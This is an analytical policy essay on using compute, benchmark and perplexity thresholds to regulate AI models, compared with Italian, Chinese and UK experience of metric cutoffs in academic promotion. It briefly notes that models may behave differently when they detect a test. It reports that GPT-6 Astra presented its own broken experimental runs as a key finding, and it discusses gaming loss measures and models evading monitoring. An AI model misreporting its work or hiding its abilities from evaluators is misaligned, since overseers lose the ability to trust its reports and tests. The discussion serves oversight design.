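A benchmark score resembles an impact factor in that it is usually an average, anyone can look it up, and it carries prestige, which gives people a reason to raise it. The comparison is an inference, and it is imperfect because a benchmark score at least describes the model tested, whereas an impact factor describes a journal and gives little information about any one paper in it.

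The Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, shows how an average can conceal differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would probably care more about the software engineering scores, yet a pass mark of 165 on the overall index would cover Astra and not Fable.

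*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method, explains that the index uses *item response theory*, which estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. The method can therefore place two models on one scale even if nobody has run both on the same benchmarks. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The chance is 50% if the two are equal and 88% if ability is 2 units higher. Anthropic used the method in the safety-policy evaluations of its model Claude Mythos Preview, so an index of this kind already informs a company's safety decisions.

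The estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 (confidence interval 151.5 to 158.4) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0). With a pass mark of 153, Gemini 3 Pro would pass and GPT-5.2 would fail, though the data can't show which is better. A pass mark of 150 would fall inside the intervals of seven models.

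Even so, a score can provide information that training compute doesn't. In the same table, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scores 129.3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scores 127.7, with overlapping intervals, so the two are about equally capable. But Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the Llama model took 3.8 × 10^25, so only the Llama model is over the European threshold.

### Leaked questions, chosen results and saturation

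A model that has seen a benchmark's questions and answers during training can recall the answers without being able to solve the problems. If a model can solve 70% of unseen questions and has memorised a fifth of the benchmark, it will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%, enough to pass a reliability test with a pass mark of 75%. On a test of dangerous knowledge, memorised answers would make the model look more dangerous than it is, which does less harm if the score only triggers a closer look.

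Researchers can check for leaks by writing fresh questions. In 2024, a group at Scale AI, a data company, wrote about a thousand new school mathematics problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models scored several percentage points lower on the new set, while the most advanced models did about as well as on GSM8K. Leaks do raise some scores, but the effect varies a great deal between developers, so a regulator can't correct for it by taking a fixed number of points off everyone's score.

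A developer can also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. It found that some companies had tested several private variants and published only the scores they liked. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality too, so we can't work out from this how much selection raised its published score.

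Saturation is probably the more serious problem for upper bounds. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that AI models saturate new benchmarks year after year, and that developers sometimes train them to the test. The formula above shows why a saturated benchmark stops being informative. A model 5 units better than the questions gets 99.3% of them right, and a model 6 units better gets 99.8%, a difference of half a question on a 100-question test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has also concluded that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

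Replacing saturated tasks also causes problems for anyone using a fixed pass mark. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If a model scores 100% on one task and 60% on five others, its average is 67%. Removing the solved task lowers its average to 60%, although the model hasn't changed.

Models may also perform differently when they detect a test.

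### Nearly tied on the index, 17 points apart on real work

In November 2026, Epoch AI compared six models' index scores with their performance on tasks that its staff do regularly. It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met that standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the staff tasks, 17 points behind Fable 5.2.

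In the previous round, in October, the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models had both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues still counted this as failure because the score was the share of rubric items that a model satisfied, and those may have been the easy ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models under test, an error that would have required a human employee to redo the analysis.

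The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses a stricter measure, the Remote Labor Index, which is the share of freelance projects on which human judges rate the AI's work as at least as good as a paid professional's. The best score was 2.5% when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%.

These two ways of scoring can give very different numbers for the same model. If each project has ten requirements and a model meets each requirement 80% of the time, independently of the others, its average rubric score is 80%, but it completes only 0.8^10, or 11%, of projects. A pass mark of 50% is therefore ambiguous unless the drafter says which score it applies to. For a dangerous task with many steps that all have to work, the share of complete successes is the better guide, though a person who can fix the model's mistakes doesn't need it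 to get every step right.

Epoch AI's test also has weaknesses. One research group sets the tasks and grades the results by hand, which takes much more work than running a benchmark. The 17-point gap might be larger or smaller on other organisations' work, but it shows that a near-tie on an index is poor evidence that two models are equally useful, and presumably poor evidence that they are equally dangerous.

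### The perplexity proposal

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist published on 22 November, set out the company's proposal for shared limits on AI progress based on *perplexity*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and is harder to saturate than benchmark scores. It is another way of expressing loss, the quantity that links training compute to capabilities.

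To compute perplexity, researchers show a model text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each actual next token. If the probabilities for four tokens were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of 1/256 is 1/4, and perplexity is one divided by that, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. The *log-perplexity*, or loss, is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. A better model has a lower perplexity and a lower loss. It might have given the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, for a perplexity of 2.8 and a loss of 1.04.

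OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI's models would reach a limit set 0.05 below the current level in about four months, instead of the more than two years it would have taken at the old rate. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the sample is small and that at least one researcher suspects a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

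On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the idea part of a broader proposal. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want laboratories to agree on limits that loosen as safety methods improve, and to require proof of adequate safeguards before anyone exceeds each limit. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Their post gives no figure for the first limit and does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

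Perplexity has some advantages as a threshold. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss, from which perplexity is calculated, has remained useful as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Perplexity also reflects better algorithms, which a compute count misses. Mowshowitz quotes a comment that perplexity is a better basis for pacing than compute, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. A company that found a way to train with less compute would stay below a compute threshold but still reach a perplexity limit.

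Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out these drawbacks with figures.

The first is that loss measures only pre-training, so it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards them for solving problems. The figures for four OpenAI models show how much this can matter:

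| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score cited by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, though o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over a longer period, noting that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were released almost three years apart.

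The second drawback Kaplan names is that the measure is very easy to game. A developer could change the training to raise the loss without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme case. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so the model's perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, yet the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but subtler versions might work. If a developer made its model give the correct token about 150 times less probability on one token in every hundred, the average loss would rise by 0.01 × ln 150, or about 0.05. That would hide more than two years of progress at the pace of 2022 to 2025.

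The third drawback is that a limit on pre-training would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models pursue things their developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and says it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A compute threshold that counts only pre-training creates the same pressure, but it could be extended to later stages of training, while a perplexity limit couldn't, because perplexity is defined on the pre-trained model.

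Scores are also hard to compare across companies. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company measured loss on its own data in its own units. Models also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 150. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their average losses per token are 1.5 and 1.25, and their perplexities are 4.5 and 3.5. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, a post on the Alignment Forum, corrects for this by converting scores to a common number of tokens.

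Lower perplexity also doesn't always mean more correct answers, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. On ten yes-or-no questions, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine of them and 0.01% on the other gets nine right and has a perplexity of 2.5. A more cautious model that gives the right answer a probability of 70% on eight questions and 40% on two gets eight right, but has a lower perplexity of 1.6.

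Larsen and colleagues list four problems that Pachocki had already conceded. Laboratories are hard to compare, the measure is not tied to evaluations that anyone could act on, it ignores advances outside pre-training, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. They add that laboratories would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so capabilities could jump if the limit were lifted or a company broke it. They also think today's pre-trained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. They still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a flawed standard can be amended and would still slow progress.

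The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to track loss alongside the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The gaming and reinforcement-learning objections are strong against a limit on perplexity alone but weaker against a rule that applies when a model crosses either a loss limit or a capability limit. Among the models in the table above, such a rule could cover GPT-4.5 because of its loss and o3 because of its capability, and a developer trying to avoid it would have to distort both measurements. But Kaplan's additions bring back the usual problems with benchmarks, and measuring whether a model can evade monitoring is likely to be harder than measuring its mathematical ability.

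### What a pass mark needs

The questions have to be new to the model. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for comparing perplexity across companies, and the same arrangement would suit other tests. Outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes, but the tester could publish each set after retiring it. Running the test on the developer's servers exposes the questions to the developer, so the tester should use each set only once or insist that the company keep no copy. The LessWrong post on upper bounds suggests using unsolved problems, which have no answers to leak, but checking a proposed solution may take experts.

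Outside testers should also decide how to run the model, because its score depends on which tools it has and how long it may work on each question. In a test of dangerous abilities, the developer benefits from a low score, so testers should give the model every advantage that a determined user could. If a developer runs the test more than once, it should report every attempt, including those on versions it never released.

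Error bars matter most when a score is near the pass mark. A model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly scores 86%, with a 95% interval from about 83% to 89%. If the pass mark is 85%, a model whose true rate is 84% will pass by luck more than one time in four. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie on the safe side of the threshold. Under that rule, a model that must stay below 85% on a test of dangerous knowledge would fail with a score of 83%, because its interval reaches about 86%. This would put the burden of uncertainty on developers, who could narrow the interval by agreeing to a longer test.

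Both the result and the test should have a stated expiry. A result should lapse when the developer trains the model further or gives it new tools. It should also lapse after a fixed period, because users find better ways to use the same model. A test should lapse when leading models come close to full marks. Article 51 of the AI Act partly does this by requiring the Commission to update its benchmarks and compute threshold as technology advances. When a pass expires, the model should lose its exemption until it is retested, because an old low score on a test of dangerous abilities is no longer an upper bound on those abilities.

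## What replaced the cutoffs in research assessment

Thresholds based on compute or benchmark scores can misclassify a model, and the usual remedy is to let people examine the case. Universities have more experience with this remedy than AI regulators do. Italy added expert judgment to its cutoffs in 2012, China told universities in 2020 to stop relying on paper counts, and the UK has long used peer review for its national assessment. The Italian evidence is the most detailed, because the ministry briefly published every applicant's indicators along with the committee's decision and reasons.

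### What Italian committees did with their discretion

In the first round of the habilitation, 77.2% of applications met the numerical requirement. Marzolla found that the share of these applicants who then qualified varied by discipline, from 19.5% under the strictest committee to 99.7% under the most generous. Half of the committees rejected more than half of the applicants who had met the requirement.

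This is the main reason that overall success rates ranged so widely, from 15.4% in genetics and microbiology to 81.1% in ear, nose and throat medicine. Rates also differed between disciplines in the same broad area. In experimental biology, 72.5% of applicants qualified, nearly five times the rate in genetics and microbiology, although both disciplines had the same three types of indicator and each had medians based on its own professors.

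Each committee seems to have had its own standard and applied it fairly consistently, so the spread doesn't look like random noise. Each committee judged applicants for both ranks, and disciplines that were strict with candidates for full professor tended to be strict with candidates for associate professor too (a correlation of 0.77). The rules let committees set their standards separately, and nobody compared them before the results came out.

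Written reasons could have made up for some of this by showing rejected candidates what the committee had wanted. In a later paper, Marzolla analysed 53,805 of the final reports. Each contained a joint assessment and one from each of the five members. The median report was about 1,000 words long, or roughly 170 words per assessment. Some committees did much better. The one for manufacturing technology discussed every publication whose full text a candidate had submitted.

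Others wrote very little. One rejection called the candidate's publications "of limited quality" without saying what was wrong with them. In another discipline, a committee member wrote assessments of two candidates that differed in only three words. The successful candidate got "good" for the contribution of their publications and "excellent" for their other qualifications, while the rejected candidate got "fair" and "good". Reports on rejected candidates were also no longer than reports on successful ones. In three-quarters of disciplines, the average lengths differed by about 2% or less.

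Heavy workloads explain only part of this. Committees with more applications wrote shorter reports, but the correlation was weak (about −0.3). Marzolla checked the procedure against the ten principles of the Leiden Manifesto and judged that it met five, including the principle that numbers should support expert assessment. A procedure can evidently satisfy that principle formally and still give rejected candidates almost no explanation of the experts' decision.

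### Whether the indicators took over

Baccini and colleagues concluded from Italy's experience that there was a "concrete risk" that systems combining indicators with expert review would turn into systems based on indicators alone, though they said this needed more research. Their data were national citation patterns, which show how researchers behaved but not how committees decided.

The first round's decisions suggest that committees did not defer entirely to the numbers. If they had, nearly everyone above the medians would have qualified, and success rates would not have varied so much between disciplines.

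In a sharper test, Marzolla compared pairs of applicants in which one did at least as well as the other on all three indicators and better on at least one. A committee that followed the numbers would never reject the applicant with the better figures and qualify the other. In the median discipline, this reversal occurred in 15% of pairs for associate professor and 20% for full professor. A committee that qualified 43% of applicants by drawing lots would produce it in about 25% of pairs (0.57 × 0.43), so the typical committee followed the numerical order only a little more closely than a lottery would have. Some reversals had good explanations, such as a productive researcher applying in the wrong discipline.

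Committees could waive the numerical requirement, but only about 1,240 of the 25,342 successful applications (5%) had missed it. Some applicants below the cutoffs were presumably weaker in other ways, but many committees made no exceptions at all. According to Baccini and colleagues, later rounds removed the waiver, so after 2012 a candidate below the cutoffs could not qualify.

The cutoffs therefore excluded some candidates, and the committees chose among the rest. This is enough to explain why researchers cited themselves more, because a candidate who must clear a cutoff before anyone reads their work has a reason to raise their citation count, however independent the readers are. The collapse claim is probably right about what candidates respond to but wrong, at least for the first round, about how committees reach decisions.

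If regulators examine AI models above a compute threshold and can designate others, the Italian record suggests they will rarely use that power. This extrapolates from assessing professors to regulating AI models, but the same reason applies, since making an exception takes more work and courage than applying the rule.

Some later committee members thought the cutoffs were too weak. Altomare, Galizia and colleagues (2023), surgeons who had served on a national committee from 2021 to 2023, wrote in *Scientific requisites for academic advancements in Italy* that candidates could reach the minimums too easily, because researchers publish ever more papers, accept authorship of work they barely contributed to, and join studies with hundreds or thousands of named authors. They described a typical pattern in which someone with 20 years of modest output suddenly published about 70 papers a year during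 the pandemic, or one every five days.

They also described a reason for inconsistency unrelated to the cutoffs. Each committee had to choose at least six kinds of qualification from an official list of ten, and candidates needed at least three of those chosen. Two successive committees in the same discipline could choose different qualifications and reach opposite verdicts on the same person. This is one committee's account rather than a measurement, but it fits the spread in the first round.

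After judging people by hand for two years, the surgeons asked for better metrics. They wanted the h-index to exclude self-citations and suggested versions that adjust for co-authors and career length. One version first divides each paper's citations by its number of authors, so a paper with 60 citations and six authors counts as having 10. They still wanted committees, but thought the existing minimums made the committees' job harder.

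### How the habilitation ended

Parliament abolished the habilitation in July 2026, mostly for reasons that had little to do with citation counts. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the six rounds qualified more than 71,000 people, of whom fewer than 40,000 then got a post. According to Il Post's *È stata approvata la riforma dei concorsi universitari proposta dal governo* (2026), the government said the qualification created false expectations by seeming to give people a right to a professorship. The procedure had also become a common source of lawsuits.

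The Italian parliament's papers on the bill also include a complaint about how long qualifications lasted. A qualification was originally valid for four years, but successive changes extended this to twelve. The cutoffs were supposed to show that a candidate had been productive recently, and a qualification valid for twelve years can't show that. Candidates were also evaluated twice, once by the national committee and once by the hiring university.

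The replacement, Law 129 of 16 July 2026, removes the national committees. Eurydice's *National reforms in higher education* (2026), an EU summary, explains that candidates now declare themselves that they meet requirements for research output and scientific qualifications. The ministry will set these requirements by decree for each group of disciplines, after a proposal from ANVUR, the agency that computed the old medians. Universities run the competitions, and most members of each panel are outsiders drawn by lot from national lists. People who already hold the habilitation don't need to make the declaration until their habilitation expires.

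Numeric minimums will probably survive, because an output requirement that candidates can certify online almost has to be something they can count. In *Reclutamento universitario*, the academics Ciavarella and Cacucciolo (2026) say the reform goes in the right direction but is still mainly bibliometric and bureaucratic. They begin with John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry despite a fairly short publication list, and argue that good universities ask for a few works and have independent experts read them properly.

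Italy used to apply a threshold and then a national judgment of candidates. It has kept the threshold and removed the national judgment, which is nearly the reverse of what the reform movement asked for. Only the hiring university now judges candidates, through a panel that will assess 10 to 15 publications from each.

The law leaves the most important details to two decrees. According to CNSU (2026), the national council that represents university students, the decree on output requirements was due within 90 days of the law taking effect, and the one on who can sit on panels and how the draw works was due within 60. On 4 November, Ciavarella and Cacucciolo wrote that the decrees were late, and neither appears to have come out since. So nobody can yet say whether the new minimums will be higher or lower than the old cutoffs, or whether they will use citations.

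Ufficio Documentazione e Studi's *DDL Università* (2026), a dossier from the opposition Democratic Party, says that the law requires the ministry to update the minimums after two years and then at intervals of at least five. That is more definite than the European rule for the compute threshold, which the Commission must update only "when necessary". But the five-year minimum prevents the ministry from correcting a bad number quickly, and it sets no deadline for later updates.

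### Favouritism and the draw

Italy introduced the medians partly because people did not trust professors to choose fairly, and ending national selection revived that worry. Critics of the law include unions and 144 scientific societies. According to Il Post, they fear it will produce the opposite of what the government intends, with universities designing competitions for candidates they have already chosen. In the opposition dossier, the deputy Sara Ferrari says that 80% of Italian teaching staff studied at the university where they now teach, compared with an average of 55% in Europe and 35% in the UK. A party that voted against the law chose these figures, but they describe the years when the habilitation was in force. They suggest that national cutoffs did not open up local hiring, which weakens the argument for bringing them back.

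The government says the law will reduce nepotism, and the minister, Anna Maria Bernini, denied in the Senate that the new panels create a risk of it. On 30 July, the ministry signed an agreement with the national anti-corruption authority to work together on the principles behind the decrees, according to il Giornale's *Università, MUR-ANAC firmano protocollo per trasparenza nei concorsi e reclutamento* (2026).

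The law's main safeguard is the draw for panel members, and its strength depends on the size of the panel, which sources report differently. Il Sole 24 Ore describes five members, or three in small fields, with four of the five external and drawn from a list of 40. Ciavarella and Cacucciolo report five members for full professorships and three for associate professorships.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a panel decides by majority, its internal member favours a local candidate, and 5 of the 40 people on the national list would also support that candidate. On a five-member panel, the candidate needs at least two of those five among the four members drawn from the list, which happens about 7% of the time. On a three-member panel, one supporter among the two drawn is enough, and the chance rises to about 24%. A university that wanted to steer the result would clearly prefer the smaller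 panel. If Ciavarella and Cacucciolo are right, the weaker protection applies to associate professorships, through which many people get their first permanent chair.

The other safeguard is an evaluation by ANVUR of the people hired, three years after their appointment, which will affect the university's funding. Ciavarella and Cacucciolo consider this the reform's weak point because such evaluations currently count for little. They propose guaranteeing recruitment a minimum weight in performance funding. They also propose evaluating the university's choice as well as the hired person's later publications, since a university can pick a productive insider over a better outsider and still get a good evaluation.

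Academics disagree about whether the national committees were worth keeping. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Farewell to Asn worries academia* reports that in May 2024 the National University Council, an elected advisory body, suggested keeping the habilitation and enabling its committees to assess the quality and originality of publications. Some of the council's humanities members later wrote to the minister that replacing national assessment with essentially quantitative criteria was a return to the past. Associations of business, law and political science scholars found the end of the two-stage system reasonable, provided that scholars had a real say in setting the minimums.

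Antoniotti (2026), in *Concorsi universitari*, thinks that neither the new law nor a national competition will cure local favouritism, and proposes that universities recruit only outsiders and handle promotions separately. This would remove the conflict of interest rather than relying on a numeric cutoff or a lottery to contain it. AI rules could similarly bar assessors from judging a developer they have recently worked for.

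### China's rules against counting papers

China went further than Italy in telling assessors to stop using numbers. In February 2020, the education and science ministries told universities not to base hiring and promotion directly on the number of papers in the Science Citation Index (a Clarivate database) or on the impact factors of the journals that published them. They also told universities to stop paying bonuses for papers. The science ministry wanted assessors to judge basic research by a small set of representative works.

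The new policy also introduced a numeric threshold. The science ministry said that, in principle, at least a third of a researcher's representative works should be in Chinese journals. This requirement is meant to strengthen the country's own journals, but it works like a cutoff. A researcher with five representative works would need at least two in Chinese journals, whether or not those two are among the researcher's five best.

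The effect of the rules is hard to establish. Chinese researchers' output of indexed papers kept growing after 2020, but this doesn't show that the rules had little effect, because research spending was also growing and the pandemic, which changed what scientists everywhere published, began at almost the same time. A better test would track promotion rules and pay scales at individual universities and compare those that dropped paper counts early with those that dropped them late, as the Italian studies compared fields with and without citation cutoffs.

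Incentives are another reason for caution. A university that must stop counting papers still has to rank its applicants, and if it is still judged on its position in international rankings, it has a reason to prefer people with many citations. Committees may therefore keep considering these numbers even after ministries remove them from the rules.

### What DORA and CoARA changed

The main evidence on the reform declarations comes from studies of what universities write in their policies. In 2019, six years after DORA, McKiernan and colleagues examined promotion and tenure documents from universities in the United States and Canada, in *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure evaluations*. Among research-intensive universities, 40% mentioned the impact factor or a closely related term. Of all the universities that mentioned it, 87% supported its use in at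 least one document, and none prohibited it. DORA had asked institutions not to use the impact factor in these decisions, but many of these universities had never signed it.

*Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) is the widest survey, covering 532 policies on promotion to full professor from universities and government agencies in 121 countries. Quantitative measures remained popular but were not universal. The preference for citation-based indicators was strongest in upper-middle-income countries, and policies differed more between regions than between disciplines. This last finding weakens the case for cutoffs, because citation habits differ a great deal by discipline and a sensible rule would differ with them.

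Both studies describe policies at one moment, so they can't show whether a declaration caused a change. Comparing signatories with non-signatories would not show this either, because universities that already disliked the impact factor were more likely to sign. Committees may also depart from the written policy, since members who have read that the impact factor is banned still know which journals are prestigious.

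According to CNSU, Italy's evaluation agency, ANVUR, signed the agreement that CoARA oversees and promised to use bibliometrics only as a complement to other evidence. The 2026 law makes ANVUR responsible for proposing the output minimums. Whether that breaks the promise depends on the missing decree. Minimums that exclude only people with almost no publications would still be a complement to other evidence, but minimums anywhere near the old medians would exclude many people before anyone had read their work.

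People working on reform don't claim that it is finished. In *From interdependent movements to shared action*, Shawrav et al. (2026) still list overreliance on journal prestige among the well-documented problems of research assessment. They also say that reform initiatives in assessment and publishing act largely in parallel and may send universities inconsistent signals. National systems differ too much for one remedy to fit them all. Their methods range from peer review to bibliometrics, and the RoRI Atlas of Assessment, an online catalogue from the Research on Research Institute, classifies them along eight dimensions. The Atlas describes how the systems work but doesn't measure their effects.

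The declarations have changed what respectable institutions say about metrics, but there is much less evidence that they have changed who gets promoted. A voluntary code against misusing compute figures in AI regulation is unlikely to work much better unless someone checks the decisions that use those figures.

### What peer review costs

The UK's Research Excellence Framework is the best-known national exercise based mainly on expert judgment. Some of its panels can consult citation data, but none may use impact factors. The 2021 round assessed 185,594 outputs and cost about £471 million, most of it spent by the universities on preparing their submissions. This comes to roughly £2,500 per output, which overstates the cost of reviewing each one because the money also paid for work on thousands of case studies about the effects of research outside universities.

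Italy's national committees were cheap by comparison, mainly because most members' time was not paid for separately. The 184 members from abroad received €16,000 each, or €2.9 million in total (Marzolla), about €50 per application. The main burden was the members' time. If all five members of a committee had spent one hour on each application, the first round's 59,149 applications would have taken about 296,000 hours, or some 185 years of full-time work. An hour is not enough to read a dozen papers, so members would have had to spend far longer or skip most of the reading.

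Critics of metrics tend to give little attention to the strongest practical argument for numbers, which is that a cutoff takes almost no work to apply once the data exist. When a system has far more cases than readers, removing the cutoff may lead to hurried judgment rather than careful judgment. The reports with three changed words are a fair example.

### How often reviewers agree

Reviewers also agree with each other less than people outside universities might expect. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of journal reviewing and found an average *kappa* of 0.17, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two reviewers each accept half of the papers they see, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and with a kappa of 0.17 they would agree only about 58% of the time.

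Groups do better than individuals, but by less than one would hope. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two committees, which disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. The conference accepted a little over a fifth of submissions, and two committees choosing at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35%. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. The organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021 and got much the same result.

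These figures concern single papers, and a career is easier to judge because there is more evidence. Adding independent reviewers also helps. Bornmann and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.34 between two reviewers' ratings. Under a standard formula, the average rating from five such reviewers has a reliability of (5 × 0.34) / (1 + 4 × 0.34), or 0.72. This large improvement is a good argument for five-member committees.

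But the formula assumes that the five reviewers form their opinions independently. Italian committee members often wrote nearly identical individual assessments, so their committees may have had little more information than a single reader. An AI regulator that asks five experts whether a model is dangerous would have the same problem if the experts talk before they write, or if they all rely on the developer's own test report.

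### Numbers as protection against patronage

Defenders of metrics also argue that a numeric rule ignores who supervised the candidate. Some Italian evidence supports this. Abramo and D'Angelo, whose work Marzolla summarises, looked for applicants whom committees rejected despite strong indicators or qualified despite weak ones. Applicants without a university post tended to fare worse than their indicators would predict, so a rule based only on the indicators would have treated them better than the committees did.

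The study can't prove that the committees were unfair, because it measures merit by the indicators. A committee that read the papers may have seen weaknesses that the counts missed, or valued experience that outsiders lacked. Still, the bias is in the direction that people who distrust patronage would expect, and it appeared under rules meant to limit it.

A published cutoff also lets a rejected candidate show that an official made a mistake, for example by pointing out that they have 30 more citations than it requires. A committee's verdict that their work is "of limited quality" gives them nothing to check. This advantage disappears when the agency keeps its data secret, as the Italian agency did with its medians. Small AI developers might value it more than any other advantage, since they are less likely than the largest companies to know the officials who would otherwise decide.

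## Writing a rule that joins a threshold to judgment

A published number protects a company or a professor from officials who play favourites, and human judgment can correct the number's mistakes. A drafter who wants both has to decide which comes first and what happens if officials do nothing. Research assessment and AI policy offer four main designs.

### Four designs

In the *Italian form*, a case must reach a threshold before anyone judges it. An official computes the candidate's figures, and a committee reads the work only if those figures are high enough. After the waiver ended, committees could reject candidates above the cutoffs but could not approve anyone below them. An AI law of this kind would let a regulator examine a model, and impose duties on it, only if its training used more than, say, 10^25 FLOP.

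Mistakes below the threshold would mostly go unreported, though, because developers prefer to be below a compute cutoff. Italian candidates, by contrast, had every reason to protest when a clerical error made them miss the cutoff.

Under a *rebuttable presumption*, the duties apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold, and the provider can end them by proving that its model is not the kind the law is meant to cover.

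A *filter followed by testing* sets a threshold low enough that many harmless models exceed it. Every model above the threshold undergoes a standard test, and the duties depend on the result. Much less depends on the number than in the Italian form, where the medians excluded about half of serving professors. A good filter should exclude only models that no sensible regulator would want to examine.

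Under *guided discretion*, the law lists indicators and officials weigh them case by case, so no number decides the outcome by itself. Judges could do something similar without any AI statute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that a court hearing a negligence claim might treat training compute as a sign that the developer should have foreseen the harm. The ruling would come after the harm, but the prospect of one might make developers more careful.

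### How the European procedure works

The EU's AI Act combines a presumption above 10^25 FLOP with guided discretion below it. Under *Article 52*, as published online by the European Commission, a provider may argue in its notice that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission rejects arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated", and the model keeps its classification.

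Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a provider's arguments might succeed if they show that its model's abilities do not match those of the most advanced models. The Commission strongly advises the provider to supplement benchmark results with a description of the model's architecture, size, training data and methods, and the tools the model will use. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response.

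Providers generally can't use safety measures to argue against classification. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission reasons that these measures reduce a risk the model still presents. A provider therefore can't escape classification by training its model to refuse every question about pathogens. This seems sensible, because the duties exist partly to make sure that such safeguards work.

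A notice may be due before training starts, when the provider can only forecast what the model will do. Abilities don't always follow forecasts. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped, although some researchers think such jumps come from how tests are scored. The Commission can consider information that arrives after the notice, and it can set conditions in its decision for a later reassessment. If it accepts the provider's arguments, the extra duties end then, but Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision.

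The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Providers below the line don't have to notify the Commission, so the alert is one of the few ways a case can reach it from outside.

Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation, which cover the model's parameters, the quality or size of its training data, its training compute (or related figures such as cost, time and energy), its kinds of input and output, its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, its reach among businesses, and its number of registered end users. The Annex doesn't weight these criteria, and a recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the Act, calls for an "overall assessment" of such criteria. The Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, which matters for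 AI agents. The Commission can amend the criteria by delegated act.

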